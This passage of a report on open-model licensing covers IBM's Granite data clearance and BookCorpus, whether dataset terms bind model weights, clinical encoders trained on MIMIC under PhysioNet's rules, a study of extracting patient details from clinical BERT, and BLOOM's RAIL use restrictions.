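*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) provides a more direct test, in medicine. Li trained two versions of a decoder that classifies the results of clinical trials, one on all 2,657 articles in the training set and one on the 1,431 with permissive licenses, and released only the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the full version scored 0.940 and the released one 0.925. Excluding the other articles may have lowered the score by somewhat more than this difference, because the released version also took longer inputs, a change that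 had improved its results during development.

### What IBM's clearance process records

IBM puts its training data through a clearance process with technical, business and governance reviews. According to *Granite Embedding Models*, the process records at least six things about the data:

- a description of the content
- the intended use
- the data classification
- licensing information
- usage restrictions
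- an assessment of sensitive information, including personal information

Several of these overlap with Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. Unlike a datasheet written for publication, the process lets staff write down legal doubts without revealing them to a potential plaintiff. A review before training can also stop someone from using a dataset. The exclusion of MS MARCO suggests that IBM acts on the terms it finds.

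But the public can see only what kinds of information IBM records, not the entries themselves. IBM names many of the datasets in its descriptions of the training data, but it doesn't give the license, restrictions and review decision for each one. Customers have to trust that IBM's reviewers read the terms correctly, and can't tell how they handled hard cases.

### BookCorpus in the Granite models

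BookCorpus is a hard case in the training data. *Granite Embedding Models* lists it as part of data described as "suitable for enterprise use". IBM used the books in an extra training stage before training on question-and-passage pairs. The encoder turned a sentence with 15% to 30% of its tokens hidden into a vector. A small second network then had to restore the original sentence from this vector and a copy with 50% to 70% of its tokens hidden. Because so much of that copy was hidden, the network could do this only if the vector captured most of the sentence's meaning. For the larger English model, IBM ran this stage on 56 million sentences from Wikipedia, BookCorpus and StackExchange.

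IBM used BookCorpus twice in training its next English models. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) lists it in the pretraining corpus of the encoders, which follow ModernBERT's design, and among the sources of about 200,000 sentences for the sentence-restoring stage. IBM tried other mixtures for that stage and found that this one gave the best search results. The company describes the models as "trained exclusively on enterprise-appropriate data" and promotes their "transparent data provenance".

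IBM lists BookCorpus in both reports but doesn't explain there how it got through clearance, given the notices against redistribution that Bandy and Vincent found in the books. It also doesn't specify which copy it used, which might have been the original files, the later replacement BookCorpusOpen, or a selection of its own. IBM might have removed books with restrictive notices, obtained permission, or concluded that it didn't need any. The clearance record may well contain the answer, so it would be wrong to assume that IBM lacked permission, but a customer can't check.

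BookCorpus does not appear in the 2026 multilingual report's description of the training data. The encoders' main sources are two large collections of web text, supplemented by Wikipedia, StackExchange, arXiv papers and code. IBM does not explain the change, and the reason may not be legal. The recipe also omits the sentence-restoring stage, which IBM had already found didn't help in its first multilingual models.

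The books still contributed indirectly to the smaller multilingual model, though. IBM started its training from the weights of the small English R2 model, whose training included BookCorpus. The 2026 list of sources alone doesn't show this.

IBM's treatment of MS MARCO and BookCorpus looks inconsistent, possibly because MS MARCO's restriction is on its home page, where any reviewer would see it, while BookCorpus's are scattered through thousands of books. The same applies to text from the web. IBM describes GneissWeb, its filtered collection of web pages, as composed of "open, commercial-friendly sources". Yet *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), which sorts text by legal risk, puts general web pages in the high-risk group because their licenses are often unclear. MS MARCO's passages also come from web pages, and whether the company that collected the pages attached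 a noncommercial notice makes little difference to the people who wrote them.

### Does a data license bind the weights?

Suppose a company downloads BGE-M3 under the MIT license and puts it in a product, but never downloads MS MARCO. Whether Microsoft's terms for MS MARCO can still affect the company raises separate questions under contract law and copyright law.

The contract argument for a restriction is strongest against the developer. Anyone who uses MS MARCO agrees to use it only for noncommercial research, at least under the GitHub version of the terms, and training a model for businesses arguably falls outside that. A contract can also forbid things that copyright law would allow. The argument is weaker against a company that downloads the model, because the company has agreed only to the MIT license, and contracts don't normally bind people who aren't party to them. Microsoft's terms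 don't require developers to pass the restriction on, and the only penalty they mention is losing the right to use the dataset. A developer could also dispute that using a file amounts to agreement.

Copyright doesn't depend on agreement, so it could bind people who never accepted a license. Training involves copying text, and that copying was an infringement if it went beyond what the owner allowed and no exception applied. An owner might also argue that the weights are a copy or an adaptation of the text. A developer could reply that the weights are numbers derived from millions of passages together, and that an embedding model gives its users vectors rather than text. This reply would be weaker if someone could recover particular passages from the weights.

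Microsoft warns that it may not own the rights in the web documents. The owners of those rights could object to a noncommercial model as well as a commercial one, because Microsoft can't license rights it doesn't have. A noncommercial label is therefore a poor guide to the copyright risk in the passages.

In the United States the developer might not need a license, because the fair use doctrine allows some copying without permission. Min and colleagues say a court would consider, among other things, whether the model is for commercial use, whether the work is factual or creative, and how much of it the developer copied. They note that the doctrine tends to favor systems such as classifiers, which use text without reproducing it, over models that might repeat it word for word. This should help encoders, but commercial use counts against the developer, and BookCorpus's novels would probably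 be harder to defend than web passages on how to become a radiology technician. Even if a fair use defense succeeded, the developer could still face a claim for breach of contract.

American trial courts have begun to rule on whether training a model is fair use, with mixed results. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided in Delaware in February 2025, the judge rejected fair use for a legal search tool. Ross had trained the tool on legal questions with good and bad answers, which a contractor wrote using summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The tool didn't generate text, but it competed with Westlaw. In June 2025, two judges in California accepted fair use defenses from Anthropic and Meta for training text-generating models on books. The Anthropic ruling did not extend fair use to the company's library of pirated copies, and the judge in the Meta case said that authors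 with better evidence of harm to their market might win.

The Ross case is the closest to search models, and it is a reason not to assume that a model is legally safe because it only produces vectors. But none of these three rulings decided whether a dataset's noncommercial term also applies to weights trained on it, or binds someone who later downloads them. In October 2026 Li concluded that it was legally unsettled whether a developer may openly release weights trained on restrictively licensed articles. That is one researcher's reading and not a legal opinion, but Li acted on it by keeping the full version of the model private.

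NVIDIA's and IBM's choices also don't establish whether a dataset's terms legally apply to the weights of a model trained on it. A company might avoid MS MARCO because it thinks they do, or only because other data is less expensive than a possible lawsuit.

### What a model card needs to list

Because the law is uncertain, users who want to judge the risk need facts about the several stages of a search model's training. The table lists what a model card would have to include, with examples from the Granite models.

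| Stage | What the card should list | Example from Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Each corpus, the version, and its terms | The R2 report names BookCorpus but not which copy |
| Extra training before the pairs | The same, even for a small amount of text | About 200,000 sentences from three sources in R2 |
| Training on pairs | Each set of pairs and its terms, plus any set left out because of its license | Natural Questions and SQuAD included, MS MARCO excluded |
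| Synthetic data | The model that wrote it, that model's terms, and the source of any text it was given | Mixtral and Phi-3.5 wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs |
| Learning from another model's scores | The teacher model, its license and its training data | A version of Mistral-7B that IBM had trained on pairs |
| Starting weights | The earlier model and a link to its card | The small multilingual model starts from a small English one |

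The last two rows are easy to overlook. A developer can remove a restricted dataset from its own list and still start from a model trained on that dataset, or train a new model to imitate such a model's scores. It is uncertain whether the restriction applies to the first model's weights, and even less certain whether it applies to a model derived in either of these ways. Users can't consider the question if the model card doesn't mention the earlier model.

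The card should also give the license terms, because people define "permissive" differently. Min and colleagues include Wikipedia's share-alike license in a category they consider quite permissive, while Li excludes share-alike articles and IBM trains on Wikipedia. A user who sees only "enterprise-friendly" or "commercially licensed" can't tell which standard the developer applied.

Li's paper is a good example of how to report unresolved licensing questions. Besides counting the articles under permissive licenses, Li discloses that the released model started from an earlier one whose training texts nobody had individually checked for licenses, and that the software for selecting passages relies on word counts from all the articles, including the restricted ones. These details let a hospital's lawyer decide whether they matter. NVIDIA could do something similar for NV-Embed-v2 by moving the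 explanation for its restriction from the discussion thread to the model card and naming the datasets that led to the restriction.

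## Clinical encoders: models trained on restricted hospital notes

Doctors and nurses write hospital notes for their colleagues, so developers can't collect them from the web. Most developers of clinical encoders have used MIMIC, a set of American hospital records that researchers can get only by signing a data use agreement. The agreement limits how they may use the notes but has no explicit terms for models trained on them. Some developers have released their encoders under the same agreement, while others have put theirs on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

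### MIMIC and its data use agreement

The records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers get them through PhysioNet, a medical data repository based at MIT. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 patients in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which covers 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022. Both databases consist largely of measurements, prescriptions and billing codes, but encoders learn from the written notes, such as discharge summaries. The notes for MIMIC-IV are in a companion dataset.

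Before releasing MIMIC-III, Johnson and colleagues removed the 18 kinds of identifying detail listed in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, which puts every stay between 2100 and 2200 but preserves the intervals within it. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old. Software searched the notes for names and other identifying details, using dictionaries and text patterns. Ethics boards at the hospital and MIT waived patient consent because the project didn't affect patients' care and the records were de-identified. Like the writers whose books are in BookCorpus, the patients never agreed to the use of their data, but the boards considered the question of consent and their reasons are public.

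To get the records, a researcher takes a course on research with human subjects and signs PhysioNet's agreement, which has ten terms. These are the most relevant to someone training an encoder:

- They will not try to identify any person or institution in the data.
- They will not share access to the data with anyone else.
- They will use the data only for lawful scientific research.
- If they find details that could identify someone, they will report them to PhysioNet.
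- If they publish results openly, they will also publish the code.

Either side can end the agreement, but the researcher's obligations continue afterwards.

As with MS MARCO, it is unsettled whether a dataset's terms bind the weights of a model trained on it. But PhysioNet has a stronger contract argument than Microsoft, because each researcher applies individually and signs an agreement. The argument also depends partly on whether anyone can recover patients' notes from an encoder, which experiments can test. If someone can, publishing the encoder would look a lot like sharing access to the data; otherwise, it is harder to say what the developer has shared.

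### PhysioNet's guidance on models and online services

In its April 2024 *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC*, PhysioNet asks researchers to treat anything derived from MIMIC "as containing sensitive information". Researchers who want to share a derived dataset or model should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data.

This guideline is phrased with "should" and isn't one of the ten terms. PhysioNet doesn't explain what happens if someone ignores it, or whether it applies to models released earlier. Some researchers follow it. In October 2026, for example, PhysioNet published synthetic notes that a language model had written by rephrasing MIMIC notes, and limited access to approved users.

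PhysioNet has also become more cautious about online AI services. It has long held that the agreement forbids sending MIMIC data to third parties through such services. However, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested four that researchers could use: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. For Azure, researchers had to opt out of human review.

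PhysioNet's September 2025 notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*, covers MIMIC and datasets derived from it. The notice doesn't recommend any service by name. PhysioNet says it can't verify what outside companies do with data, and it makes researchers responsible for complying. Outside services may not retain the data, and PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may keep logs or temporary copies. It strongly recommends running models locally instead.

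The new rules are still somewhat unclear, because PhysioNet repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through such services but then lists the settings to check before doing so. Users of encoders can mostly avoid the problem, because an encoder with 150 million parameters runs easily on a hospital's or university's own computers and the notes never have to leave them.

### Bio_ClinicalBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT

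Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* that nobody had yet released a BERT model trained on clinical text, and they released several. They made the one now called Bio_ClinicalBERT by taking BioBERT, a version of BERT further trained on medical research papers, and training it on notes from MIMIC-III, which contains about 2 million.

Alsentzer and colleagues found that their models did better than general ones on three common clinical tasks but worse on two tests of finding names and other identifying details. They attribute the weaker results to de-identification. MIMIC-III has placeholders instead of names, so an encoder trained on it has few real examples to learn from.

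In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this and other problems by using a newer encoder. They continued training a ModernBERT checkpoint on 50.7 billion tokens of medical research papers and abstracts, together with 20 clinical datasets, and then on the clinical data alone. They list the size of each dataset, but people outside the ModernBERT team know far less about the 2 trillion tokens used to train the original model.

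| Dataset | Country | Kind of text | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV Note | US | Clinical notes | 1,765.7 |
| MIMIC-III | US | Clinical notes | 1,047.7 |
| CheXpert Plus | US | Radiology reports | 60.6 |
| Inspect | US | Radiology reports | 2.8 |
| MedQA | US | Medical exam questions | 2.0 |
| MTSamples | Not reported | Clinical notes | 1.7 |
| CORAL | US | Progress notes | 0.7 |
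| Simulated Resp. Interviews | Canada | Simulated patient care | 0.6 |
| ADE Corpus | Several | Clinical notes | 0.5 |
| MedNLI | US | Clinical notes | 0.5 |
| Brain MRI Stroke | Korea | Radiology reports | 0.2 |
| Gout Chief Complaints | US | Patients' main complaints | 0.2 |
| ACI-BENCH | US | Clinical notes | 0.1 |
| CHIFIR | Australia | Pathology reports | 0.1 |
| Negex | US | Discharge summaries | 0.1 |
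| REFLACX | US | Radiology reports | 0.1 |
| Eye Gaze CXR | US | Radiology reports | 0.03 |
| ID-68 | UK | Clinical notes | 0.02 |
| PriMock57 | UK | Simulated patient care | 0.01 |
| Q-Pain | US | Invented case descriptions | 0.01 |

The table's rows add up to about 2,884 million tokens. The two MIMIC datasets supply 97.6% of them, and the five datasets from Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada supply about 0.03%. Almost all of the encoder's clinical text comes from one Boston hospital, but the model card, also titled *BioClinical ModernBERT*, describes the training text as coming from "diverse institutions, domains, and geographic regions" instead of a single source. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that MIMIC's share limits the diversity they achieved. The card omits this warning but includes the table, so readers can calculate MIMIC's share themselves.

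The table also helps in judging the test scores. One of the five tests asks models to recognize conditions in 2,270 notes from MIMIC-III. The smaller BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1 on it, compared with 48.4 for the ModernBERT model it was built on. Sounack and colleagues attribute the large gains on this test to better adaptation to clinical language and the ability to read long notes. But the encoder was trained on MIMIC-III six times over, so its training data probably included the test notes, though not the answers. Training on MIMIC-III doesn't guarantee a good score, since Bio_ClinicalBERT was trained on it too and scored only 25.8. Another test uses notes from MTSamples, which the table also lists.

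The attempt to improve the detection of identifying details seems to have worked, as the smaller model scored 82.7 on this task, compared with 74.2 for Bio_ClinicalBERT. Some of the added datasets, including CheXpert Plus, have realistic invented names in place of the real ones. These names may not explain much of the improvement, because ModernBERT scored 78.3 without any of this clinical training.

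### Where the encoders are hosted and on what terms

Both encoders are on Hugging Face. According to Ecosyste.ms' *clinicalBERT*, a third-party record, the code repository for the 2019 models has an MIT license and directs users to Hugging Face. Sounack and colleagues also used the MIT license for BioClinical ModernBERT, including the intermediate checkpoints in Sounack's *BioClinical-ModernBERT-checkpoints*. The smaller model has 13,200 downloads and the larger one 19,200, according to Sounack's page for the collection.

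EntityBERT is a useful comparison because it is also a set of BERT encoders trained on MIMIC-III. Lin, Bethard and colleagues (2022) released it through PhysioNet two years before the guideline.

| | Bio_ClinicalBERT | BioClinical ModernBERT | EntityBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical text | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and 18 smaller datasets | MIMIC-III |
| Host | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | PhysioNet |
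| Terms | MIT | MIT | PhysioNet's license and data use agreement |
| Stated use | Clinical language tasks (in the paper) | Classification, search and question answering, after further training | Tasks about clinical events and times, such as whether a note rules out a condition |
| Stated limits | Weaker at finding identifying details (in the paper) | None on the card; the paper mentions MIMIC's share and English only | May not suit other kinds of task, or text that isn't clinical |

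BioClinical ModernBERT's card has instructions for loading the model and training it further. It has no section on limitations or privacy and lists no out-of-scope uses, so a hospital would find no advice on whether the encoder is suitable for decisions about patients. The table of datasets also has no column for their terms of use. Someone who read only the card would see the MIT license but wouldn't learn that most of the clinical text was obtained under a promise to use it only for research.

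In the paper's main text, Sounack and colleagues thank PhysioNet for access to several of the datasets but don't mention permission to publish a model. They released theirs a year after PhysioNet asked researchers to share such models only on its own site. This doesn't establish that the team broke the rules. Two of its members, Alistair Johnson and Tom Pollard, helped create both MIMIC databases and presumably know PhysioNet's policy better than most people. The team may have obtained permission, or decided that the guideline was only advice. It may also have considered an encoder trained on de-identified notes safe enough to publish.

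A third member, Eric Lehman, had already studied that risk. In 2021 he led the best-known attempt to extract patients' details from a clinical encoder.

### Trying to extract patients' details from BERT

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model trained on notes that still contained patients' names. The researchers had no such notes that they could share, so they replaced the names removed from MIMIC-III with random names from American census data, which appeared in the notes of 27,906 patients. They then trained several versions of BERT on these notes and tried to recover the patients' conditions from the models.

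The simplest attack gave the encoder a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition, then ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted. The score was the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have, so random guessing would score 0.5. On conditions taken from billing codes, BERT scored 0.614, while ignoring the name and ranking conditions by how common they are in MIMIC scored 0.926.

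Lehman and colleagues then made the task easier by inserting the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes. The score barely changed, at 0.616.

They also trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors, using patients whose conditions the attacker already knew. It scored 0.917 when given the name and the condition, and 0.932 when given only the condition. The name therefore didn't help, and the classifier had mostly learned which conditions are common. They trained another classifier to predict whether a name was in the training notes. It scored 0.508, hardly better than the 0.498 it scored with the original BERT, which wasn't trained on MIMIC.

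Two results are less reassuring. One version of BERT was trained only on short sentences that each joined a patient's name to a condition. Given a first name, it could tell surnames in its training data from other surnames with a score of 0.733, so an encoder can learn names if it is trained on little else. Lehman and colleagues also had BERT generate text, which it does badly. Of the generated sentences that contained a patient's name and a condition, 23.5% gave a condition the patient had, compared with 12.2% for the original BERT. They consider this inconclusive because the encoder may only have learned which conditions are common in the hospital.

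The study is good evidence that simple attacks on BERT don't work, but it doesn't rule out better ones. Lehman and colleagues point out that MIMIC is an unusually difficult target because only 0.3% of its sentences contain a patient's surname. Notes from another hospital might mention names more often.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the encoders on Hugging Face. In one respect those encoders should be safer than the models in the experiment, because de-identification removed nearly all the names before training. But a rare disease, an unusual job and the circumstances of an accident could be enough to identify someone without a name, and Lehman and colleagues tested mainly for links between names and conditions. BioClinical ModernBERT also differs from the BERT they attacked. It reads passages of up to 8,192 tokens, its larger version has 396 million parameters, and some patients'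 notes appear in both of the MIMIC databases it was trained on. Sounack and colleagues left this overlap in because they expected it not to harm training. They measured accuracy and speed, but the paper's main text reports no test of whether patient details can be recovered from the model.

The evidence of leakage is stronger for models that generate text. Subramani and colleagues' 2026 results on email addresses and phone numbers in the Pile, for example, came from decoders. *Clinical-T5* (Lehman and Johnson, 2023) cites earlier research in which a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters memorized sensitive text, while one with 110 million leaked very little. The Clinical-T5 models, trained on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, have both an encoder and a decoder, and Lehman and Johnson noted that leakage is more likely in a model with a decoder. They released the models only on PhysioNet and wrote that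 the models "should not be distributed to non-credentialed users."

Two years later both of them were on the team that published BioClinical ModernBERT openly. The two decisions are compatible if they think an encoder alone is much less likely to leak, and the 2021 experiments give some support for that view. Lehman and colleagues had also advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data, and gave MIMIC as an example. Yet they released their own test models, which were trained on notes with invented names, only under PhysioNet's agreement, in *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021). That release also included notes and lists of patients' conditions, which PhysioNet's terms clearly cover.

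### Gated release and open release

Anyone who wants EntityBERT has to complete the same course and sign the same agreement as someone who wants MIMIC-III. PhysioNet then has a record of who has the model, and each of those people has promised not to identify patients.

Restricting a model to researchers with MIMIC access adds very little work for them, since they have already done the paperwork. It also adds little protection against them, because they can read the original notes without attacking a model. The restriction stops everyone else from attacking the model to recover notes, but also from using it at all.

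Restricting access places a considerable burden on other users. Access to MIMIC-III takes at least a week to approve, and in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant further delays because of staffing changes, according to its *Latest News* (2026). Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain datasets to comply with a US rule on sensitive personal data. A gated model could become unavailable in those countries in the same way.

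The biggest drawback may be the limit on use. PhysioNet's agreement allows only scientific research, so a hospital could study EntityBERT, but it would be hard to justify using the model every day to sort referrals. The MIT license on BioClinical ModernBERT allows that use. Hospitals are the obvious users of a clinical encoder, and much of the benefit of training one is lost if they can't use it in patient care.

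A developer could check who downloads a model but not limit its use to research, and the check doesn't have to take place on PhysioNet. To use the model in one Hugging Face repository, people must prove that they have completed the PhysioNet-style course, accept the license for EHRSHOT, another set of health records, and agree not to use the model in experiments that harm people. For a model trained on MIMIC, though, dropping the research limit would depart from PhysioNet's guideline to use the same agreement as the source data.

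Present evidence seems to favor the open release of encoders trained on de-identified notes. Nobody in the studies above recovered a real patient's details from one, and the benefits to hospitals are fairly clear. The case would be stronger if developers tried to extract notes from each model before publishing it. For models with a decoder, or encoders trained on notes with real names, the evidence is against open release.

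The main reason for doubt is that an open release can't be reversed. If someone finds a working attack, PhysioNet can stop distributing EntityBERT, and people who already have it will still be bound by their promise not to identify patients. But Bio_ClinicalBERT has been public since 2019, and nobody knows who has copies.

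## BLOOM: a license that forbids named uses

BigScience, a research project with more than a thousand participants, released BLOOM in July 2022. The license for this 176-billion-parameter decoder forbids 13 uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Most of the developers in the earlier sections only advised against uses they thought unwise, if they mentioned them at all. BLOOM generates text, but the developer of an encoder could attach the same kind of license, and BigScience also made embedding models from BLOOM.

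### Choosing sources by language

BigScience began in May 2021 as a one-year project, with computing time on a French public supercomputer. Its participants wanted a model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, but trained on better-documented text in more languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes ROOTS, the corpus built to pretrain the model, which has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

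The project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the cleaning. At hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, participants entered sources in a shared catalog and documented each one. This produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or language group.

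The catalog and similar hand-picked lists supplied 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a corpus extracted from the February 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. BigScience added OSCAR partly because the chosen sources provided about a third less text than the computing budget required. The scraped share is higher than 38%, because the hand-picked portion includes Common Crawl pages from 614 websites that participants selected.

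Native speakers set the cleaning thresholds for each of OSCAR's 13 languages, and the filters removed between 5.2% of the documents (Basque) and 48.8% (Bengali). BigScience used a list of flagged words, as C4 did, but asked contributors to target pornographic spam rather than sexual terms in general, and the filter removed a page only if its proportion of flagged words was too high. This should have spared many of the medical and legal pages that C4's blocklist deleted, though Laurençon and colleagues don't report removal rates by dialect.

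The text in ROOTS is spread very unevenly across languages. English makes up 30% of it, while the 21 languages that the model card lists as Niger-Congo together make up about 0.03%. One of these, Chitumbuka, has 170,360 bytes, roughly the length of a novella. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM translated very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba, so a user who read only that the model covers 46 languages could easily expect too much of it.

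Laurençon and colleagues also disclose that, because of a bug, the code from GitHub included only files under the GPL. That license requires people who distribute modified versions to keep its terms and add no further restrictions, but BLOOM's license consists largely of such restrictions. It is unsettled whether the GPL has any bearing on a model's weights, as it is for MS MARCO's terms.

### Access to the corpus

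BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper Le Monde, for permission to use their text. After considering the licenses, the privacy risks and its agreements with the original holders, it made 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS available for download. Users must commit to the project's ethical charter before downloading them. Researchers who need the rest can apply for access.

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) proposes a more permanent arrangement, an international organization in which data providers sign agreements with the institutions that host their data and people can ask for their data to be removed. Removal works only if users haven't made and shared their own copies, so the plan depends on controlling access. BigScience had hoped to set up the organization but ran out of time before training began.

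BigScience did build a search engine for the corpus, described in *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023). Anyone can use it to search all of ROOTS, including the parts that BigScience can't distribute. The tool shows passages of about 128 words, masks most personal details, and has a button for reporting a privacy or copyright problem. Researchers have used it to find that BLOOM should not be evaluated on XNLI, a multilingual reading test. But Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that the governance structure operated only while the project lasted. People who find their own writing in ROOTS can report it, but they have no assurance that anyone will remove it.

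### The thirteen forbidden uses

BigScience first considered a noncommercial license. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, the participants found it hard to define a commercial use, and often whether a use was commercial mattered less to the risk of harm than other things about it. They wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) instead, which restricts particular uses and allows commercial ones. The full text is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022). In shortened form, users agree not to use BLOOM:

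- to break any applicable law
- to exploit or harm minors
- to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to spread personal details that could be used to harm someone
- to publish text without clearly stating that a machine generated it
- to defame, disparage or harass people
- to impersonate people
- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations
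- to discriminate against or harm people because of their social behavior or their known or predicted personal characteristics
- to exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause harm
- to discriminate against people on legally protected grounds
- to give medical advice or interpret medical results
- to produce information for law enforcement, courts, immigration or asylum, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime

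About half of the forbidden uses concern writing or spreading text, which an encoder doesn't do. The others would suit an encoder well. A classifier built on an encoder could reject benefit claims automatically, interpret pathology reports or score asylum applications.

### Passing the restrictions on

With MS MARCO, the contract argument weakens as soon as a model reaches someone who never agreed to the dataset's terms. BigScience tried to prevent this in BLOOM's license. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative, or offers either as an online service, must include the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own terms and give recipients a copy of the license. They may choose the rest of their terms. In its *BigScience RAIL Guide*, SK Telecom tells developers that a fine-tuned version of BLOOM must carry the same license or equivalent restrictions.

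The license's definition of a derivative covers both fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and new models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. A search encoder trained on questions that BLOOM had written might fall outside this definition, since it wouldn't perform similarly to BLOOM. The license doesn't cover ROOTS, and the source code is under Apache 2.0.

The license's remedies are weaker than the duties it imposes. BigScience reserves the right to restrict a violator's use of the model, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or modify its output. It could do this on a service it ran itself, but it has no practical way to control a copy on someone else's computer. The license also does not expressly end a user's rights for breaking a use restriction, whereas Microsoft's terms for MS MARCO end a violator's rights automatically.

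Lawyers distinguish a promise in a license from a condition. Someone who breaks a promise may owe damages for breach of contract, while someone who fails to meet a condition may lose permission and infringe copyright. BigScience grants its license "subject to" its terms, which leaves it arguable whether the use restrictions are conditions. BigCode, a later project that develops models for programming, removed the doubt in its own RAIL by making compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants". Even an explicit condition helps the licensor only if copyright protects a model's weights.

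### A term and a piece of advice

In the model card, BigScience (2022) lists "usage in biomedical domains" as out of scope. This is guidance, and it covers almost anything medical. The corresponding binding term in the license is much narrower and forbids using BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

| Use of BLOOM | Model card | License |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a patient's test results | Out of scope | Forbidden |
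| Sorting medical research papers by topic | Out of scope | Allowed |
| Ranking job applicants for a recruiter to review | Out of scope | Not named, but possibly forbidden |

A hospital that used BLOOM to sort research papers would be going against the developers' advice and would be responsible for any bad results. Using it to interpret blood tests would also breach the license, even if the results were excellent. Jernite and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the license discourages known harmful uses and the model card contains information that might help people understand the model.

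### Should a license restrict uses?

The case for restrictions starts with what developers know about their model. BigScience's participants had tested BLOOM and knew that it produced false statements that looked factual, so they were well placed to rule out medical advice. Legislators were slower, and in 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, though BigScience borrowed from the draft. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which made the case before BLOOM existed, presents such licenses as a complement to legislation. The licenses would let developers and others, such as the people who create the data, set terms based on how they think others should use a system.

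Critics of these licenses worry that each developer may forbid different uses, so someone who combines several models would have to comply with every list at once. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, support the licenses but concede much of this criticism. They argue for standard clauses, so that the licenses don't confuse users or lose their force, with room for special restrictions in fields such as medicine.

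Standard wording wouldn't help if it were vague. For example, a program that ranks the job applicants in the table predicts personal characteristics, such as reliability, and the applicants at the bottom lose the chance of a job. A literal reader could say the program harmed them "based on" predicted characteristics, but the same reading would rule out much of insurance and lending. Anti-discrimination statutes also use broad language, but courts have spent decades interpreting them, and nobody has interpreted this clause.

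Clear clauses can also restrict people they weren't meant to restrict. In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the user murawaki, who studies ways of hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, objected to the clause on machine-generated text. The technique could help people evade censorship, but it fails if the text is labeled as machine-generated. BigScience promised to discuss the objection.

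The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a version of the license for other models, says that in such cases users with a harmless purpose can ask the licensor for an exception. This works for a company that has time to ask and a named licensor. It would be of little use to a dissident, and BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand people whose project has ended.

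For the same reason, it is hard to see who would sue. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because someone always could, but admits that their mere presence might not stop misuse. Deterrence is plausible for a company like SK Telecom, whose staff read licenses, but a spammer running a downloaded copy has little to fear.

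The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software doesn't allow a license to restrict anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. BLOOM's ban on medical advice means its license doesn't meet this definition, regardless of whether open models also need open data. ScanCode LicenseDB accordingly puts the license in the category "Proprietary Free". The RAIL Initiative still calls its later licenses "Open RAIL", and explains that "open" refers to free access and redistribution.

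The two sides want different things from a license, so a name can't settle their disagreement. Open-source developers want to reuse a component without asking what it is for. BigScience's participants thought this was too much to promise for a model they knew could do harm. Their argument was stronger in 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act, though many countries still have no comparable law. A narrow clause seems defensible if it is backed by an organization that intends to enforce it. BLOOM's license has some narrow clauses, but no organization that intends to enforce them.

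### The license-drift audit

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people follow the duty to pass on license terms, using records of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. The paper calls the loss of license terms between one stage and the next "license drift".

Jewitt and colleagues selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them by name. Because a name might appear only in a comment, a program then analyzed each file's structure to confirm that the code loaded the model. Other software identified the licenses in each project's license and notice files. The researchers then compared the model's license with the project's, using a table of compatible licenses.

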